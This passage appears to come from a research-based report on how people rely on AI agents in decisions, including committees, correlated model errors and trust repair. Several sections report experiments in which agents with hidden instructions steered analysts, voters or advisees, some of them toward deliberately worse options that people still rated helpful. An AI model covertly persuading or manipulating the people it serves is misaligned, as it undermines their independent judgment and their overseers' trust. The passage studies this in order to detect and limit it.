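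In the questionnaire at the end, the four groups gave similar ratings of their trust in the system. An organisation that relied on the questionnaire would have missed the fall in checking. The experiment can't show that detail itself caused the fall, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how they estimated uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step diagram was clear enough for people to feel they could judge the answer without looking elsewhere.

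In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, "cognitive forcing", which makes people engage with the problem before they accept an AI's answer, improved their reliance on the AI, and so did a second opinion. Showing the AI's uncertainty and explaining its answer with examples had no effect.

### When the second opinion is the same opinion

Good advice can also fail to help because people misjudge how much it adds to what they already know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, with or without an AI's estimates of the probability of disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they moved towards its estimates, but on average their accuracy did not improve. Very confident estimates improved their assessments, while uncertain ones made them worse.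 The patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help the radiologists.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight and treated those estimates as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The harm comes from the second error, which economists call correlation neglect, because it leads the radiologists to count the same evidence twice. Giving the estimates too little weight cannot by itself explain the harm, since someone who only undervalues new evidence still gains something from it.

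The 100 cases show what changes when evidence overlaps. In the original table, the person and the agent make mistakes independently, since 70% of 80% is 56%. If both had read mostly the same reference letters, they might each be as accurate as before but be right and wrong together more often:

| | Independent evidence | Overlapping evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Only the agent right | 24 | 15 |
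| Only the person right | 14 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |
| Share right when the two agree | 90% | 81% |
| Best possible score | 94 | 85 |

A person who assumes independence will be too sure of an answer that the agent shares. They may also change a good answer to a bad one. Suppose a member wants to know whether a supplier is reliable, and at the start thinks the odds are even:

1. The member reads a glowing reference. Reliable suppliers get such letters three times as often as unreliable ones, so the odds are now 3 to 1 in favour.
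2. The member finds a record of late deliveries, which is four times as common among unreliable suppliers. The odds fall to 3 to 4, a 43% chance that the supplier is reliable, and the member decides against it.
3. The agent, which has read only the reference, reports a 75% chance. Those are odds of 3 to 1, and they contain nothing the member didn't know, so the odds should stay at 3 to 4.
4. The member takes the report for a separate opinion and multiplies by three again. The odds become 9 to 4, a 69% chance, and the member approves the supplier.

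The reference letter has now counted twice and the late deliveries once. The error would be worse if several agents had all read the letter.

Distrust would have protected this member. If the member had given the agent's report a fifth of its proper weight, the odds would have come to about 0.93 to 1, and the decision would not have changed. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this happens in general. In their model, λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and β is the weight the person gives the AI, where 1 is full weight. For a person who ignores the overlap completely, the AI's help does harm when two conditions hold:

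λ > 1 − β/2

AI's capability < [(β + 2λ − 2) / β] × person's capability

Capability here measures how much evidence the person or the AI has. If the person already has 90% of the AI's evidence and gives the AI's view full weight, an AI with less than 80% of the person's capability makes the person less accurate. At half weight, the limit drops to 60%, so fewer AIs do harm. But low trust in a strong AI wastes good evidence. The best level of trust therefore depends on the AI's capability and on how much of its evidence the person already has.

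The average harm in this model is small. A person who is right 76% of the time alone and gives the AI full weight would be right about 75% of the time in the worst case. By the same formulas, no one who gives the AI full weight loses more than about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, but a person who gives it more than full weight can lose more.

Kong and colleagues then looked at existing data in which 315 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model's advice. The advice raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, even though people gave it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. At such low trust, their model predicts that advice does harm only when overlap exceeds 86%. The data also ruled out the idea that people ignore overlap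 entirely.

Too little trust was the larger problem with GPT-4o, which scored 88% alone, while the people it advised scored 85%. People followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. In a simulation, a rule that followed it in 92% of them raised the score by 2.6 points. A similar rule for Llama scored 1.4 points lower than people actually had, probably because people could read Llama's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes.

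A committee is more likely to double-count evidence than these people were, because its members and its agent will probably work from the same file. The agent could list the documents it used for its rating, so members can see which ones they have already considered.

### Letting a formula decide

If people combine evidence badly, an organisation could merge the person's and the AI's answers with a formula, or send each case to either the person or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that most cases in their study would be best decided by either the radiologist or the AI alone. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have been best left to a radiologist with AI help.

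Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that both approaches have limits. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, the things it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and finely calibrated if this also holds within narrow kinds of case. The methods that Nalisnick and colleagues studied for merging answers can preserve the AI's calibration but lose the person's, because the formula includes only the person's answer, such as "reliable", and not how certain the person was.

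Sending each case to one party avoids this loss, but a program has to choose the party. It must distinguish the kinds of case that the person handles better, and the more expert the person, the finer those distinctions have to be. This becomes impossible if the person uses information that the program doesn't have. One member of the committee, for example, may know about a lawsuit involving a supplier that is not mentioned in the file. A program that has only the file can't identify that supplier as one to leave to that member.

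Nalisnick and colleagues also cite a proof that, apart from trivial rules, no fixed rule for merging calibrated forecasts can guarantee a result at least as good as the worst of them. This is compatible with the model by Kong and colleagues, in which an ideal person who combines the evidence correctly always does at least as well as either source alone, because that person knows how much the two sources overlap and a fixed rule is applied without that information.

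These results are a reason to keep people involved in the decision when they have knowledge the agent lacks, but they don't show that people will use that knowledge well.

### From one person to a committee

All of these measures were designed for one person with one adviser. In a committee, members can also catch each other's mistakes about the agent or persuade each other to make them.

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, an early comparison of groups and individuals, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants received advice from COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that several American states have used, and decided either alone or by consensus in a chatroom. Groups followed the program more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate.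 When groups overruled a wrong recommendation, they were more confident in that decision than individuals were.

Judging from the chat logs, one reason may be that groups sometimes used the program's answer to settle a disagreement. If the supplier committee does the same, the agent will have the most power when the members are evenly split. Groups whose members had more varied ways of thinking relied on the program less, but this didn't make them more accurate either.

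A later experiment suggests the opposite. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and to six groups of four, all with help from an AI. The AI's answers were scripted, with 13 right and 6 wrong. Both individuals and groups did better with the AI, but the groups relied on it less and gained more from talking to each other than from the AI.

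Six groups are very few, so the conflict may be due to chance. The difference between the tasks could also explain it. A student who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, and the group then doesn't need the AI. But nobody can show that a defendant will reoffend, so a group that disagrees has little besides the AI to settle the matter. Rating a supplier is more like predicting reoffending than solving a puzzle, which is a reason to expect the committee to rely on its agent. Timing may also matter, because some of the student groups discussed each puzzle before they saw the AI's answer.

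### How trust spreads

A committee has more than one kind of trust to measure. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review, describes trust at the level of the individual, the pair and the whole team, and notes that trust in a teammate can change regardless of the team's results. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) covers an AI that corrects a human adviser, and its questionnaire measures trust in the adviser, the AI and the team separately. A committee trial could do the same, since an agent that publicly corrects a member might gain trust at that member's expense.

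Distrust could spread by either of the routes Deutsch and Gerard described, informational or normative influence. If one member says that the agent invented a delivery date, the others learn something about its reliability, which improves their calibration. If that member only rolls their eyes whenever the agent speaks, the others may stop quoting it to avoid looking naive, without learning how reliable it is.

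There is little evidence on how this happens in mixed groups. Wang and colleagues describe research on human–agent teams as fragmented, with many studies limited to one phase of a team's life or to one problem, such as trust calibration. They found few studies of how teams form or develop over the long term.

A trial could test this. In half of the committees, the organisers would show one randomly chosen member a case that the agent got badly wrong before the meeting starts. They would then compare how far the other three members follow the agent in each half. The trial would need cases where the agent is right and cases where it is wrong, so that the organisers could tell whether the others had become more careful or just more hostile.

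### After an error

An agent will eventually make a mistake that everyone sees, and most research on how this affects trust has studied robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises this research as showing that trust can partly recover, and that an explanation combined with an apology is among the most effective responses. Detailed explanations work better than general ones. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations that found mixed results.

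Trust is harder to repair after repeated errors. In one experiment that *When Robots Say No* describes, none of the repair strategies brought trust back to its earlier level, but the robot kept making mistakes, which may not have left people time to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which also reviews earlier experiments, reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as errors add up. A broken promise reduces trust more than a simpler response would have, so an agent should not promise the committee that a mistake won't happen again.

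Who corrects a chatbot's error also matters. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared ways of correcting a social chatbot's error. Self-correction was the only one that gave people the right information without making them think less of the chatbot. They took the admission as a sign of honesty and the error as a good-faith mistake. Even so, some trusted the chatbot less than they had before the error.

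Whether the committee should regain its trust in an agent depends on why the agent failed, though most of this research treats recovered trust as a success. If the agent misread one table and now reads such tables correctly, the members should trust it as much as before. If they already knew it was wrong about one supplier in five, neither another such error nor an apology should change how much they trust it. If the error reveals a weakness that nobody has fixed, they should keep trusting it less on cases of that kind, and a charming apology that restored their trust would do harm. A good repair can be identified from the two rates, because people then switch to the agent's answer more often when it is right and keep their own just as often when it is wrong.

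*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes managing trust continuously instead of repairing it after it is damaged. It argues that trust changes during any mission, so a robot should monitor signs of people's trust and adapt its behaviour to keep trust high enough for the task. That makes sense for a robot searching a hazardous building. But an agent that argues for a position is more likely to succeed if its listeners trust it, so an organisation should be wary of letting it manage that trust.

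### Questions with no reliability to match

Trust calibration compares people's trust in an agent with its reliability, and measuring reliability requires knowing the correct answers. These can be hard to get for chest X-rays because most chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore combined the opinions of five experienced specialists and counted an AI as right if it agreed with the result. This is reasonable because the patient either has the disease or doesn't, and several good doctors are more likely to be correct than one.

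A comparison of trust with reliability is weaker when nobody measures the quality of the agent's answers. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot that estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness during a conversation, and steps in when the two are too far apart. It estimates trust mostly from whether the user accepts its answers. The trustworthiness score changes when a human observer marks an event as good or bad and rates how serious it is. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that these marks do not measure output quality. The system can therefore classify a user as trusting the chatbot too much when the user and the observer merely disagree.

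Some questions have no right answer. When an agent rates a supplier from 0 to 100 for a committee, the rating mixes predictions with value judgments. The committee can check the agent's record of predicting whether suppliers will deliver on time, but whether punctuality should count for more than working conditions in the supplier's factories is a question of value. If the agent rates the supplier at 80 because it gives working conditions little weight, that weighting has no error rate, and a member who rejects it is not underrelying on the agent.

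The committee could separate predictions from value judgments by asking the agent for both its predictions and the weight it gives each criterion. It could then follow the predictions as far as the agent's record justifies and set the weights itself. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* similarly leaves room for people to take responsibility where a decision requires value judgments. The organisers can still compute a weight of advice for the value questions, which will show how far each member, expert or not, moved towards the agent. But they have no answer key for these questions, so they can't check whether the member should have moved.

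## Measuring how far an agent moves the person working with it

The weight of advice compares a person's final answer with their first one, but people who work with an agent often have no first answer. If a member of the supplier committee asks the agent to prepare the file, the agent may propose a way to count late deliveries before the member has thought about it. A trial can still measure the agent's influence by flipping a coin to decide which way the agent leans, then comparing people's final answers under each lean. This method doesn't require a known correct answer, so it also works for questions of value.

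### What the coin flip measures

Suppose the member can count late deliveries over five years (option A) or over the past year only (option B), and both are reasonable. In a trial with many such members, a separate coin flip for each one decides which option the agent favours. The effect of the agent's stance is then

effect = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

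If the agent has no influence, the two shares are about equal and the effect is close to zero. If everyone follows it, the shares are 100% and 0%, and the effect is 100 percentage points.

The rate at which people agree with an agent can be misleading unless a coin flip decides which option the agent favours. If 90% of members would choose A anyway, an agent that always favours A gets 90% agreement without influencing anyone. With the coin flip, the same members agree with the agent 90% of the time when it favours A and 10% of the time when it favours B. Agreement averages 50%, which corresponds to zero effect.

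When the agent favours each option equally often, the effect in percentage points is twice the average percentage agreement, minus 100. Suppose people agree with the agent 86% of the time whichever option it favours. Then 86% choose A when it favours A and 14% choose A when it favours B, so the effect is 72 points. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the agent suggests, its stance determined 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, people would have made the same choice either way, and the randomly assigned stance matched half of those by chance, which brings agreement to 86%.

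The 72 points are the difference in results between two agents that push people in opposite directions. If 60% of people would choose A with a neutral agent, an agent that favours A adds 26 points and one that favours B takes away 46. The two effects average 36 points whatever the neutral result is, but a trial can only measure them separately if it includes a group with a neutral agent.

For ratings, the effect is a difference between averages. In the averaging model, the committee settles at 50 with an agent that argues for 80 and at 35 with one that argues for 20. That 15-point gap is a quarter of the 60-point gap between the agents' positions, which matches the weight of advice of 0.25. This method doesn't require anyone to write down a first rating.

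### Fifty analysts and a farm programme

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a trial that used this method on expert work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert still makes the important decisions. To test this assumption, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention caused, to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*).

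The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for farms that wanted it. Each analyst had about an hour to estimate how much the service raised productivity and to recommend whether to expand it or end it. The work involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with both of their defensible options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
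|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Expand it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set the agent's lean. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its side honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the leans. Herdağdelen and colleagues report four effects:

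| Outcome | Effect of the lean, in points | p |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four analytical decisions | 72 | < 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |
| A recommendation that contradicts the analyst's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 | < 0.001 |

The 72 points correspond to the 86% agreement in the example above. Many analysts may have had no opinion until the agent supplied one, but the agent also changed existing opinions. KIberblick reports that when the agent contradicted a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time. The 53-point effect on switching implies that only about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them, so ordinary changes of mind explain little of the 60%.

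The direct effect on the recommendation could be due to chance. But with only about 25 analysts in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of 17 points, so it is weak evidence that recommendations are safe from influence. The agent could also have influenced recommendations indirectly, through the four analytical decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the leans on those decisions alone, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

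The indirect route works because each analytical choice changes the estimate, and the board had set a threshold for that estimate. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, puts the threshold at a productivity gain of about 3–4%. An agent that influences the choice of method can push the estimate over that threshold without arguing for a recommendation. On the supplier committee, an agent could similarly influence a member's rating without ever suggesting one, by persuading the member to count late deliveries over five years instead of one year.

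### How worrying is 86%?

Either option was defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake in the usual sense. The analysts may also have done better work with it. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips decided which option the agent favoured, not who had an agent, so they can't establish that the agent caused these differences. Still, differences that large are a good reason not to take the agent away in response to the trial.

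The trial has other limitations. KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 analysts had begun, which gives less protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data. The 72-point effect is unlikely to depend on such choices, but the effect with a p-value of 0.069 might. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years of professional analysis experience.

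Unlike an ordinary agent, the agent in the trial had also been told to take sides. An ordinary agent isn't neutral either, since it picked the same five options in 91% of test runs without an assigned lean. But it might argue for them less firmly than the agents in the trial did, and the trial doesn't measure how far people follow an agent with no assigned lean.

IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, though a trial of 50 people could detect only large differences. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports more encouraging results from 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Participants who delegated more work completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often slowed down to check the agent's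 work. The two results are compatible because an expert can spot an invalid solution but has no error to find when the agent proposes one of two defensible methods.

### Persuasion or deference

An analyst who chooses yield per hectare on an agent's recommendation might be persuaded by the agent's good reason for it, or might defer to the agent because it seems competent and the work has to get done. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, both are usually informational influence, since the analyst takes either the argument or the agent's opinion as evidence. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether it was persuasion or deference.

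When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. This doesn't show that the agent persuaded them, because an analyst who had deferred to it and then needed a reason to write down would do the same.

A trial could separate the two by varying the agent's recommendation and its reasons independently:

| What the agent provides | If people are persuaded | If people defer |
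|---|---|---|
| A recommendation with a good argument | They follow | They follow |
| A recommendation with a poor argument | Few follow | They follow |
| A recommendation with no argument | Few follow | They follow |
| A good argument with no recommendation | They move towards it | They move little |

Most people would probably do some of both, and the differences between the rows would show how much of each. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses part of this design, with three AI advisers built from each participant's own values. One adviser matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one only the reasons. Participants saw the advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas and chose which adviser they would rather ask. This measures preference, so a trial of influence would also have to record what participants decide.

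KIberblick quotes the researchers' view that the agent's influence lay in "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other, and on 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Had the coins landed the other way, most of the same people would have accepted the opposite arguments. Even if every argument was good and every analyst was persuaded, the choice between the arguments was random, so an organisation would be wrong to treat an analyst's signature as an independent judgment.

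### Argument against expert persuaders

Conversations about politics provide better evidence that arguments alone can move people. The undisclosed accounts on Reddit won many deltas but were not fairly compared with humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. People rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers analysed 18,978 conversations across four experiments.

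The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
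| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Much of the AI's lead apparently came from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, claims per conversation predicted persuasion closely, but the experiment can't isolate their effect because the limit changed length, speed and claims together.

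More claims do not necessarily make people better informed. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate, and nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. A member who works with an agent that writes long, dense replies has the same difficulty checking them.

These people did not know whether their partner was an AI, so they had less reason to defer to it for being one. Some probably guessed, as most people paired with an agent did in Ju and Aral's experiment. The AI also influenced people's actions, as well as their stated opinions. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence. The canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from zero to 12.8 pence, so the AI clearly raised donations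 more than they did, but how many times more is very uncertain.

### Eight weeks of hints

In these conversations, the persuader argued openly about a set topic, but an agent can also slip an opinion into other work. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned the participants to three groups. The first kept the normal chatbot. The second got a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic fitted naturally. The third kept the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

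| | Shift on the opinion scale, in standard deviations | Shift in support as a yes/no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The 1-point shift could easily be chance, since the plausible range is −1.6 to 3.7. The effect was weak partly because the hints were rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw a mention, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings.

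To estimate the effect on people whom the arguments reached, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the share of people that the hidden instructions had added to those who heard such an argument:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This assumes that the instructions affected nobody else. The open conversation moved people about five times as far as that, so rarity explains only part of the tenfold gap. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect either. Participants in the top third for openings in their earlier conversations heard 2.4 times as many arguments as those in the bottom third but moved no further.

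The hints were also short. A typical conversation that mentioned basic income had 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing matters too, because the survey came immediately after the open conversation but might have come weeks after a hint. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the day before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. People weren't assigned to that group at random, so the figure is only suggestive.

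### Why the effect at work is so much larger

Some of the contrast between 72 points and 1 point comes from how researchers calculated them. The 72 points is the difference between the effects of two agents that push in opposite directions, while Velez and colleagues compared a persuasive chatbot with a neutral one. The comparable figure for the analysts is the average push of 36 points. That is less than twice the 21 points from an open political conversation, so we mainly need to explain why the hints had so little effect.

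One explanation for the difference is that the analysts' agent argued openly about the question in front of the analyst, while the political hints were asides in conversations about something else. Secrecy does not explain it, because the analysts' agent also had hidden instructions. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues supports this explanation. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

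An analyst also can't finish without choosing a measure of productivity, whereas a voter who reads an aside about basic income doesn't have to decide anything. The agent is ready to carry out the option it has just recommended, while taking the other option means stopping to think and perhaps redoing some work. The analysts may also have started with weaker opinions. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before they had taken one, while the political chatbot argued against a view that most participants had already given.

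The studies also measured different things. Herdağdelen and colleagues measured a single choice, not what the person would do on the next project. An analyst who chooses yield per hectare once may have no lasting preference for it. The political survey asked about opinions that people would keep afterwards. An agent could therefore decide much of what an organisation does without greatly changing what its staff believe.

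The supplier committee's agent is more like the analysts' agent than the political chatbot because it argues openly about a question the members must answer that day. A member who prepares the file alone with the agent is in almost the same position as the analysts, but in the meeting members also hear colleagues who may object.

### What people notice

Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in any of their explanations, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick, no analyst suspected that the agent's position had been assigned, and the analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

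It is easy to read too much into the 15% figure, because people asked to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for it rather than say who suggested it. Someone who got the idea from a textbook might not mention the textbook either. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so memory was not the main problem. But they could not tell from memory how far the agent had moved them, because that depends on what they would have chosen if it had argued for the other side.

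People can also be satisfied with an adviser that harms them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options for financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an option the researchers designed to be worse. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Yet 76% to 87% of participants called them helpful, depending on the adviser and the kind of decision. Because the scenarios had a best answer, following these advisers was overreliance, which a satisfaction survey would not have detected.

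People can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still be persuaded. In the political experiment, people who used the openly persuasive chatbot rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" than people who used a neutral one rated theirs, yet it moved them ten times as far as the hints did. The hints raised that rating by only 0.13 standard deviations, though they also made people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot. Labelling the agent as having a position may therefore be fair to the committee's members without making them much harder to persuade.

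### Finding influence in the records

An organisation can learn more from the record of the work than from a questionnaire. For each decision, the record can show whether the agent or the person took a side first, whether the person asked for alternatives, and whether the person switched after the agent objected. The 77% and 39% figures for the analysts are measures of this kind. They show how much opportunity the agent had to influence people, but a member may still have chosen the agent's option for independent reasons.

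Shared wording can also be evidence of the agent's influence. If the agent writes that a five-year count "smooths out one bad winter" and the member's report contains the same phrase, the member probably got it from the agent. Shared arguments are weaker evidence, because the member may have thought of the same obvious reason independently. A trial with assigned leans solves this problem, because the effect formula can be applied to reasons as well as choices. If 70% of members give the bad-winter argument when the agent favours five years and 20% give it when the agent favours one, the agent's stance accounts for the difference of 50 percentage points (these numbers are invented).

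Records can also reveal a hidden instruction. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could send it the same prompts over time and look for changes. The committee's tests of the agent alone can also reveal an unintended default, such as always recommending a five-year count.

If every member works with an agent that favours five years, more logging can't reveal what they would have done with one that favoured a single year. Asking for the member's view first would supply part of that comparison. The organisation could also randomise which option the agent argues for when either is acceptable, and tell staff beforehand that it will do so. After 100 such decisions by different people, the estimated effect would have a margin of error of up to about 20 points either way. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large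 as the analysts' 72 points, but not one of 17.

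## Judging what several agreeing agents add

Agents are easy to copy, so the supplier committee could well have five of them instead of one. If all five rate the supplier at about 80, a member may feel that five advisers have checked it. That confidence is justified only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

### How many opinions five agents are worth

The design effect, which converts the people in a trial into a smaller number of independent people, works for agents too. If the errors of any two of *k* agents have a correlation of *r*, the number of independent opinions that the agents are worth is

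n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Five agents with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent opinions. Adding more such agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent opinions, *n*, can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.25 here. The formula also leaves out any constant bias. If every agent rates every supplier ten points too high, their average rating will also be ten points too high.

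Agents built on the same model have correlated errors because they draw their answers from the same probabilities. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, about nine in ten copies will give it. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent opinions. Their market picked the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent, and forty copies did no better than five.

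Begin and colleagues trace part of the correlation to the training stage that teaches a model to give answers that raters prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

Giving the copies different personas is an unreliable way to reduce their correlation. In the betting experiment, ten roles such as "skeptic" and "domain expert" lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. In *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), which used medical cases, different personas lowered it only from 0.69 to 0.65. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the correlation between a skeptic and an advocate ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, depending on the set of questions.

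### Different models, similar mistakes

Agents built on different models are more independent than agents that share one, but less so than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right only 63% of the time when any model dissented.

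Better models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, a task much like rating suppliers. For models of average accuracy from different companies, errors correlated at about 0.65. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers measured errors against human ratings, and a mistake in a human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

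| Agents | Correlation of errors | Five are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Models from different companies, rating CVs (Kim and colleagues) | 0.65 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Nine models from seven companies (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For yes/no votes, shared errors also limit what a majority can achieve. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume that a hidden score lies behind each vote and that these scores have a correlation of ρ. If each agent is right with probability *p*, an infinitely large majority is still wrong with probability

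Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. From 174,384 votes by 28 models, they estimated an average ρ of about 0.6 for open models from different families and 0.84 for repeated runs of one model. (These hidden correlations usually come out higher than the correlations between the errors themselves.) With agents that are right 80% of the time, the formula gives an error rate of 14% for the first kind of committee and 18% for the second, compared with 20% for one agent.

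An organisation that can choose its models should therefore consider accuracy as well as variety. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, they both accept a share p² + r·p(1 − p). At p = 20% and r = 0.36, that is 9.8%. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while halving *p* and keeping *r* at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found much the same in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, where they read 15 models' judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. A large panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84% of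 legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

Extra copies of an agent may put more pressure on a person even though they add little evidence. Song and colleagues tested this with 94 people, who discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. Everyone read the same scripted arguments, either all from one agent or from several agents taking turns. The agents agreed with the person on one issue and disagreed on the other.

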